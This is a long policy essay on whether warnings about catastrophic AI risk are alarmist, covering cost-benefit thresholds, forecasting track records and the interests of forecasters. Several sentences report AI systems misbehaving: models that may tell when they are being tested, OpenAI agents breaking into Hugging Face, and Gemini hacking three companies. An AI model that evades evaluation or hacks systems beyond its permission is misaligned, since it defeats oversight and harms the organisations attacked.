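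Bias was removed from AISI's remit while ministers were turning the institute towards crime and national security. The removal is therefore hard to blame on people who worry about extinction, even though it looks like the displacement that Wachter feared.

Concerns about present harms and about catastrophic risk also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage. Some remedies would help with both, such as letting outsiders inspect a system before anyone relies on it. The objection that one concern distracts from the other is strongest when it is about a particular budget or committee timetable, because money or time spent on one is then unavailable for the other, but even then it has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

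### The cost of acting

Michael Lind (2026) argues against new regulation in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, saying that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with any threats from AI. He thinks regulators should treat AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and leave each use to the people who already oversee that field. Lina Khan, President Biden's competition regulator, gave this view unexpected support when she pointed out that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products.

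Lind's title makes the comparison with Covid. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* supports it by arguing that governments learn less from their mistakes when they act to prevent a catastrophe, because they can present failures as necessities and use security to justify secrecy. On this view, the pandemic gives little reason to expect that AI regulators would resist politics or stick to their original task.

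This is a fair warning about emergency powers, and anyone who proposes them should say when they would end. But existing law has gaps too. Prosecutors and courts mostly act after the damage is done, and a company can't fully compensate the victims of a disaster if the damages exceed its assets. Regulating each use of AI separately would also miss what worried AISI's directors most, because a hospital regulator, for example, has no reason to examine how much of an AI company's research has been handed over to its models.

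The version of the cost argument that is hardest to answer is about rivals, and President Trump has made it about China. The Spectator calls it "a strong argument" that if one company doesn't build superintelligence, another will. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, reply that countries should agree on a treaty to stop work that could produce it. Soares would enforce the treaty by bombing data centres as a last resort, even in a rogue state with nuclear weapons. Townhall's *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026) objects that treaties have a dismal record, from the League of Nations to the Paris climate accord. The article lists only failures, so it can't show how often treaties fail, but it is right that an AI treaty would be difficult.

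After a speech in October 2026, someone asked Narayan, the British AI minister, whether domestic safeguards were futile while the United States wanted companies to regulate themselves. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, he answered that Britain had to work internationally but would go further than its allies where it needed to. Going further makes sense for cyber defence, since a well-protected hospital is safer whoever built the attacking model. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because a British law cannot by itself stop a company from training a model in California.

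### The wrong tone

Some critics accept much of the warning but dislike how people deliver it. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, written days after Trump's "hoax" posts, called anxiety about AI rational but the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible". PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and asked for a middle ground between that and "boomerism". Two months later he told Times Radio that he was "incredibly worried" about extinction. He could have held both opinions all along, so a complaint about tone is weak evidence of how someone views the danger.

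Objecting to a warning's tone is more useful when the critic asks for detail, because a minister cannot act on a warning that doesn't explain the danger. RealClearWorld (2026), for example, complained that one researcher's resignation letter declared the world in peril without explaining what the peril was or how it would unfold.

Specific detail can also make a warning easier to dismiss. *AI 2027*, the forecast that Alexander co-wrote, describes a superintelligent AI releasing a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and sending drones after the survivors. Pinker opens his essay with the passage. Each extra detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written, so readers can find it ridiculous even if the general danger is real. It is better to explain how the harm could happen without adding such details.

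Ball thinks the real counter-argument is about how the risk is framed, not about the probabilities. He was dismayed that when Geoffrey Hinton told BBC *Newsnight* that a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." She should have asked where the number came from. But that question leads back to the probabilities, and anyone who wants to show that an estimate is wrong will eventually need a better one. Paul Dixon, a doctoral student who wrote to *Prospect* in reply to Ball, agreed that independent, democratic institutions should judge the risks, but thought they should still listen to the insiders.

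### When a small probability is enough

Wachter's "close to zero" would not settle what governments should do even if everyone agreed with it. Few people would board a plane that had a 1 per cent chance of crashing, although 1 per cent is a low probability. They also consider what they stand to lose and how easily they could avoid the risk. A simple rule puts these together. A government should act when

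p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of that loss the action would prevent, and C is the cost of acting. The left-hand side is the loss the action would prevent on average.

Suppose a disaster would cost £500 billion, and a £1 billion safety measure would prevent 20 per cent of that loss. If the disaster were certain, the measure would save £100 billion, so it is worth paying for if the probability of disaster is above 1 per cent. A minister who believes the risk is 2 per cent should pay for it, even though she thinks the disaster almost certainly won't happen and people will call her an alarmist when it doesn't.

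The less protection costs, the lower the probability of disaster needed to justify it. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, the same protection would be worth up to £100 million. AISI's budget is £66 million a year. If there were a 1 per cent chance of a £500 billion disaster in a given year, the institute would pay for itself by reducing the expected loss by about 1.3 per cent.

Under the rule, someone can also accept an expert's probability and reasonably oppose the expert's proposal. If the measure would prevent only 2 per cent of the loss, the threshold rises from 1 to 10 per cent. It also rises to 10 per cent if the measure works as promised but actually costs £10 billion, perhaps because it delays useful medicines. If both are true, the threshold is 100 per cent, and the measure isn't worth buying even if the disaster is certain.

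The argument about rivals is mostly a claim that a national slowdown would prevent little harm if another country built the dangerous system anyway. The slowdown could even increase the risk if it gave the lead to a less careful developer. People who believe this aren't accusing anyone of alarmism, since they may be just as frightened as the experts. They have a reason to look for measures that would reduce the risk more, such as an agreement that includes the rival, or defences that work regardless of who builds the system.

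### Where the rule fails

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once human extinction is included in the calculation, almost any cost looks tolerable. For example, if eight billion lives are valued at only £1 million each, L is £8,000 trillion. The £1 billion measure, still preventing 20 per cent of the loss, would then be worth buying even if the probability of extinction were only about one in 1.6 million, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely.

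If L also includes everyone who might be born in future, it has no obvious limit, and any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice. The rule then supports both banning advanced AI, in case it kills everyone, and building it as fast as possible, in case only AI could stop a pandemic from killing everyone. One way to avoid this contradiction is to require a credible mechanism for an enormous loss before including it in the calculation.

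In 1942, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. Homeland Security News Wire uses the story to call for better evidence from people who warn about AI. The story could equally support asking AI companies for better evidence, because in 1942 the people who wanted to set off the explosion had to rule out the catastrophe. AI developers have no comparable calculation for systems much more capable than today's.

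The second difficulty is that the probability, p, may be a guess. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far higher. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz contrasts two studies. In one, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. In the other, a group of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate past forecasts) and other experts gave a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by the end of this century. Véliz concludes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless".

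The two groups answered different questions with different deadlines, which explains part of the gap, but it is still enormous. A threshold of 1 per cent would fall between the two figures, so whether the rule required a minister to act would depend on whose number she used. But if experts are clueless, that counts against "close to zero" as much as against "one in three". Véliz herself suspects the superforecasters are closer to the truth. A minister might do better to work out the threshold first and then ask whether the risk could plausibly be above it, which takes much less precision than estimating the risk.

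Acting can also create dangers, which are easy to leave out of C. If a £1 billion measure carried a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that cost £500 billion, its expected cost would be £6 billion, and the threshold would rise from 1 to 6 per cent. Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would cost far more. The permanent emergency powers that the Brownstone Institute fears also belong in C, although they are harder to price.

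### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The rule assumes that a government decides once, but a government can often wait and learn more. It then has to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

Whether the minister should wait depends on how fast r falls. With the same £1 billion measure and a risk of 2 per cent, acting now prevents an average of £2 billion in losses, for a net gain of £1 billion. Suppose she could instead wait two years for research that would settle whether the danger is real. There is a 98 per cent chance that it isn't real, in which case she keeps the £1 billion. In the other 2 per cent of cases she acts late. If the measure would still prevent 20 per cent of the loss by then, waiting is worth nearly £2 billion on average, and she should wait. If the delay halves what the measure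 can prevent, waiting is worth about £980 million, roughly the same as acting now. If the delay reduces it by more than half, she should act now on the weak evidence.

This example makes waiting look better than it may be, because it assumes that the research gives a clear answer before the disaster. That is doubtful if models can tell when they are being tested, or if signs of recursive self-improvement appear only after it has begun. Acting early risks entrenching a bad rule, but ministers can reduce that risk by giving the rule an expiry date. They can also begin with measures that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to report incidents, which cost little and would make the next decision easier.

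### What a critic has to show

Calling a warning alarmist becomes an argument when the critic identifies the claim that goes too far and gives a reason for a lower estimate. The reason might be that a step in the mechanism fails, or that the predicted date ignores how long something takes to build. The Lords committee did this in 2024 by giving probabilities and time frames for its doubts. Wachter partly did it too, by giving a rough probability and a rough date. She tied the probability to what people knew about the technology in 2023, so her claim can change as the technology does.

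Critics who object that a measure is too burdensome need to name it, since a ban on large training runs and a duty to report incidents impose very different burdens. They should also say what would change their minds. *AI And The Merchants of Doubt* describes how a few prominent scientists delayed action on tobacco smoke and acid rain by asking for another study and calling the models uncertain, without proving the warnings wrong. Much more is unknown about AI, so asking for another study is often reasonable, but it is less reasonable if no result would satisfy the person asking.

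The charge can also be sound against one version of a warning but not another. A critic could fairly call Burnham's "tipping point" remark alarmist, because the much more hesitant letter from AISI's directors did not support it. To call the letter alarmist, the critic would have to show that the directors should have been less worried.

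## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve. They have both overestimated and underestimated the effects of those improvements, and nobody has a track record on catastrophe. Past accuracy is therefore less help than a minister might expect in choosing between an expert who puts the danger at 10 per cent and another who puts it close to zero.

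### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. For example, about a fifth of the events she calls 20 per cent likely should happen. But calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

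The Brier score is a fuller measure of accuracy. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

(f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The lazy weather forecaster averages 0.21. A colleague who says 90 per cent before every wet day and 10 per cent before every dry one averages 0.01, although she is less well calibrated, because it rained every time she said 90 per cent. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a newer version, the Brier Index, on which 100 per cent is perfect foresight and 50 per cent is no better than tossing a coin.

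In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible, the superforecasters therefore scored (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts about 0.84.

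Both scores are very poor, but if AI had fallen short of gold, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better than the experts (0.0005 against 0.007). One miss also can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. Events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so judging a forecaster requires a large number of forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad question was part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing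 views could persuade each other, and whether good short-term forecasters held a particular view of long-term dangers. The 0.38 per cent chance of extinction that Carissa Véliz quoted came from this tournament.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. Besides the olympiad, they had predicted language models' scores on three tests, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. Both groups had made their final forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

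Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

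In both fields, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. The climate results are as good a reason not to trust specialists as the AI results are to trust them.

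Individual forecasters also failed to beat two crude rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. The comparison makes the rules look somewhat better than they are, because many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the current trend.

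The institute then sorted participants by short-term accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Politicians and campaigners therefore can't use the superforecasters' short-term record, including their forecasts about the olympiad, to defend or dismiss the 0.38 per cent figure. The accuracy measure covered subjects from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, so skill at AI questions might still be a better guide to AI risk, but so few of those questions have resolved that it would be hard to tell.

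### What worried forecasters expected of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* allows a rough test of whether people who fear AI exaggerate its progress. It covers a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter on AI, forecast AI progress up to the end of 2025. Half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

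| Outcome at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
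| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasters overestimated AI performance on only one of the five benchmarks. They were less accurate about AI's effects in the world, predicting barely half the companies' actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern. Some had expected job losses and safety fears to alarm voters.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, so these well-informed people did about as well as someone who said 50 per cent each time. With only three questions,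 that result is mostly luck. The largest error was on weapons. Many of the forecasters thought models would struggle to give a novice meaningful help with them, and OpenAI later decided otherwise. The rating describes what a model might help someone do, so it could rise without anyone being harmed.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the coming year about as accurately as people who expected them later. As in the tournament, short-term accuracy was very little evidence of whose long-term view to believe.

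### The institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters several times a year. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the claims of AI company heads about imminent superintelligence. About half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even a minister who knew which expert to trust would still face considerable uncertainty.

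In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the panel's low median forecasts for AI benchmarks and recalled that the 2022 tournament had underestimated AI progress. The panel may be making the same mistake. But a quarter of its superforecasters expected much more than the median, predicting that AI would solve at least 60 per cent of the problems on one hard programming test by 2030.

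*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, by the survey of April and May 2026, both groups had raised their estimates of how much AI would change the world. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), on a demanding definition, arrives this century, the median expert still expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. One upward revision is a normal response to news, but if the panel keeps revising in the same direction, it is reacting too slowly, because good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision.

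### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario with the drones and biological weapons that Steven Pinker quoted, predicted faster progress than occurred in at least its first year. Scott Alexander wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, who published it in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over the work of AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that this was roughly an 80th-percentile-fast scenario, which means the writers thought progress was about four times as likely to be slower than the scenario as to be faster.

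In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, on quantitative measures, the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The project had predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but bungle tasks in practice. The leading American companies were much closer to one another than in the scenario.

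People who grade their own work can be generous, and the authors had some choice in how to calculate the result. Averaging all 15 predictions would have given 75 per cent instead of 65, but to their credit they rejected the higher figure because nearly half of those predictions were about computing power. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was 66 per cent as fast as on that graph but 104 per cent as fast as on a corrected version, so quoting only one of these figures could make the forecast look either poor or excellent.

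In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the overall figure to between 70 and 90 per cent. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the project had dropped some older predictions, including its poor forecasts of mid-2025 benchmark scores. Its largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. It had also expected the Chinese government to bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but saw no sign of this.

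The AI Futures Project's forecasts for full automation of coding, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, moved back and forth over the same period. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the date three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put his median at November 2027 and Eli Lifland's at January 2030. Lifland gave an 80 per cent chance to the period from June 2027 to October 2070, a range that may be honest but is so wide that events can hardly prove it wrong.

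### The reversal of November 2026

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing faster than they had forecast. The testing organisation METR had just reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They now expected that during 2027 AI would probably become good enough at research for a company to do without any human researchers.

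Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. If METR is right, they too underestimated AI, despite being among the people who expected the most from it, and that forecast scores at least 0.92, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' score on the olympiad.

METR's evidence is weaker than the size of this reversal suggests. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but the company's redactions keep outsiders from checking the most important data. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and near the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be modest. AI's contribution to research was also one of the measures furthest behind the scenario in August and ahead of it by November,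 which is suspicious. Either something changed very quickly inside Anthropic, or forecasters don't yet know how to measure AI's contribution.

The writer Ramez Naam makes the best case that progress is slower, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used figures published by OpenAI and Google about their own internal work, where AI completed tasks of about 16 and nine minutes respectively with 80 per cent success. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, and those in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of more than threefold, probably because benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear right answers. Naam's figures cover only OpenAI and Google,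 so they can't show whether METR was wrong about Anthropic.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of AI replacing human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He complained that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when the companies first described how much of their research AI was doing. His complaint is fair only if those descriptions were reliable, and the companies had reasons to exaggerate.

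Other forecasters who publish scorecards have mixed records too. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is hard to judge without probabilities, because getting about half right is impressive only if the predictions were bold. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It counts three major predictions as on track, four as still open or too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, which was that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would fade.

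### A British official forecast

In October 2023, the British government published a forecast, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, alongside its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. The forecast ends with a table that gives each of its probability phrases a numerical range, such as 25 to 35 per cent for "unlikely". These ranges make several of its claims easy to grade, unlike the scenarios for 2030 in the companion annex.

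| Forecast for the period to 2025 | Official probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI slows down | Unlikely (25–35%) | No |
| Companies release larger, more capable language models | Almost certain (95–100%) | Yes |
| Open-source models overtake the best commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | No |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | No |
| Criminals use AI for more frequent and more sophisticated fraud | Highly likely (80–90%) | Probably |
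| Physical supply chains still hinder sophisticated AI-assisted terrorist attacks | Almost certain (95–100%) | Apparently |
| Threats emerge that officials had not anticipated | Almost certain (95–100%) | Yes |

The first four forecasts are the clearest. Their average Brier score, using the midpoint of each range, is about 0.05, which is very good. But most of them predicted that things would continue as they were, an approach that was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament. The officials took more of a risk in forecasting that open-source models would keep improving without taking the lead. This proved more accurate than the essay's prediction that those models would fade.

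The forecast about hacking was correct but went out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute's tests in December 2025 still showed models well short of full automation. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A minister who remembered that automated hacking was "unlikely" but forgot the date of the forecast would have underestimated the risk.

The evidence on crime is patchier. Professional Security's *AI safety report* includes a later British statement that attackers had used live deepfakes on a video call to impersonate bank officials and steal $25 million. That supports the claim that fraud would become more sophisticated, but one theft can't show that it became more frequent. The same statement mentions people using AI to help plan violence, which fits the officials' view that AI would help with planning but that materials and equipment would remain an obstacle.

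The officials' most modest forecast, that they would miss something, was correct. Their list of risks doesn't include the severe mental health problems that the UN's scientific panel has since linked to chatbots that flatter their users. The officials were sensible to admit that the list was incomplete, though almost any surprise would have proved them right.

Several of the more alarming forecasts are too vague to grade. The officials wrote that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content", but they gave no probability and didn't define "a large proportion", so almost any outcome would be consistent with the claim. They also expected risks to political systems to become as significant as cyber risks by 2025, but didn't explain how to compare the two.

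### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

The political warnings came just before a year of major elections, including in Britain and the United States. The officials feared that realistic bots and deepfakes (AI-generated or altered images, audio and video) would influence public debate and erode trust in government. They noted that AI tools had already persuaded people on political issues in tests. They didn't forecast that a deepfake would decide any particular election, or give a probability that one would.

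People who say warnings about election deepfakes came true and people who call them a false alarm may be arguing about different claims. One example is enough to show that someone made a deepfake of a candidate. Showing that many voters saw and believed it takes a survey, and showing that it changed the result takes a good estimate of how those people would otherwise have voted, which is very hard to get in a close election. Deepfakes of candidates exist, but no one has proven that one changed a result, so the most serious warning is neither confirmed nor refuted.

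The weaker claim about trust is no easier to check, because people have many other reasons to distrust governments. Even the 2025 survey's question on political influence ended up with no answer. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger rating for persuasion, but the company removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025.

Experts were still raising deepfakes as a concern after the 2024 elections. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* lists them among the growing concerns in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. A useful forecast before the next election would specify something measurable, such as the share of voters who will remember seeing a particular fake and think it was real.

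### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, but released only a small version. People worried that the full model would produce fake news, as Synced (2019) recalled. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*, OpenAI's researchers said that larger models tended to write more coherently, and that OpenAI limited the release because of "concerns about the larger models being misused". A staged release would give the researchers time to study the smaller versions first.

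By August OpenAI had released a version about half the size of the full model. It said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it planned to release the full model in a few months, unless its partners' research or malicious use of the smaller one changed its mind. It released the full model in November. By then it had found that people thought GPT-2's writing was convincing, that someone could adapt the model for misuse, and that its output was hard to detect. But it reported in its *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

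Critics of AI warnings often treat OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 as the standard false alarm, and they have a reasonable case. OpenAI withheld a model that seems primitive today, attracted a great deal of publicity, and then released it after finding no serious harm. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

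Still, OpenAI had warned only that people might misuse GPT-2. The lack of misuse is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public didn't have the full model during those nine months. OpenAI had been watching what people did with the smaller versions, and acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. It also predicted that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably and coherently, which fits the later evidence on AI-assisted fraud.

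GPT-2 shows that an AI company can overestimate the danger of its own model, or at least treat a small danger as a large one. That doesn't mean the next company to hold back a model is wrong, since it may have much stronger evidence, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos. If a company delays a release whenever it sees a 5 per cent chance of serious misuse, 19 out of 20 delays will turn out to have been unnecessary, even if its estimates are perfect.

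Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision as practice, arguing that people would need examples of how to handle risky research if they ever built AGI. That is a decent reason for a trial run, but it doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, and OpenAI would have caused less confusion by making it the main reason from the start.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

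A forecaster can predict every benchmark result correctly and still be badly wrong about the risk of catastrophe. That risk also depends on whether a company will use a dangerous system, whether its safeguards will fail, whether the system or its users will then do serious damage, and whether people will fail to stop it in time. Suppose two forecasters agree that a powerful enough system will exist by 2030. One gives each of those four steps a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and the other gives each 10 per cent. The first puts the risk of catastrophe at about 6 per cent and the second at 0.01 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 600, but comparing their predictions about mathematics tests would not reveal the difference.

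The Brier score can't be used to judge forecasts of extinction either. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who said 0.38 per cent will score 0.00001 and someone who said 10 per cent will score 0.01. Both are close to zero, which is a perfect score, and both will come decades too late for anyone who needed them to make a decision. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Telling a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent risk by results alone would take hundreds of comparable worlds.

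Forecasters can be tested on events that would have to come before a catastrophe, or that resemble a smaller one. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will judge that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. The Lords committee predicted that no existential risk would materialise within three years, a period that ends in February 2027. If the committee is right, that would prove little, since people who fear AI mostly expect the danger later.

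In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, Mother Jones reports. He gave no number for that claim, so if neither happens by May 2027, that will be only weak evidence against it. Lifland and colleagues' forecast that AI will be able to replace human researchers during 2027 is much easier to check. But they want companies to pause before that happens, so if the forecast proves correct, the confirmation will come too late to persuade any company to pause in time.

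## Should a forecaster's interests lower trust in the forecast?

A forecaster's interests should lower trust in her warning if they would have led her to give it even when the danger was small. How much trust should fall depends on how often she would have done that, which critics of AI companies rarely try to estimate. Politicians still argue about motives, partly because past accuracy helps little in judging forecasts of catastrophe. When Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that people should be somewhat afraid of AI, David Sacks responded with a claim about how the company would benefit.

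### What each group gains or loses by warning

AI companies get attention when they call AI dangerous, because a dangerous technology also sounds powerful. They may also attract investment or secure rules that their rivals find harder to follow. A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei has written that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down.

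Companies that warn about AI risk also invite regulation and annoy powerful people. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic told investors that its positions on safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* gives the list, citing Politico. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, although it did so because the company refused certain military uses, not because of its warnings.

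A company's interest also depends on what it is warning about. It may gain from saying that AI in general is dangerous, but it loses by admitting that its own model broke into someone's computers. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Companies have a motive to say too little about such incidents, so a minister should trust an embarrassing admission more than a general warning from the same company.

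Safety charities need donors who think the danger is serious, and someone who has worked on AI risk for ten years would find it hard to conclude that the risk was small. The charities have less reason to flatter AI companies. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This opposition is evidence against treating the charities and the companies as a single lobby.

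A government institute such as AISI can use a frightening finding to ask for a bigger budget, and its staff probably joined because they thought the work mattered. Both could lead it to overstate risk, while its dependence on companies for access and data could lead it to understate the risk. Nobody knows which pressure is stronger, so assuming that they cancel out would be a mistake.

Ministers and senior officials mostly risk blame or ridicule. If a minister repeats a warning and nothing happens, newspapers can mock her within months. If she ignores it and a disaster follows, the blame will be much worse but may fall on her successor. She therefore has a reason to play down slow dangers, and her officials have a reason to put every warning in writing.

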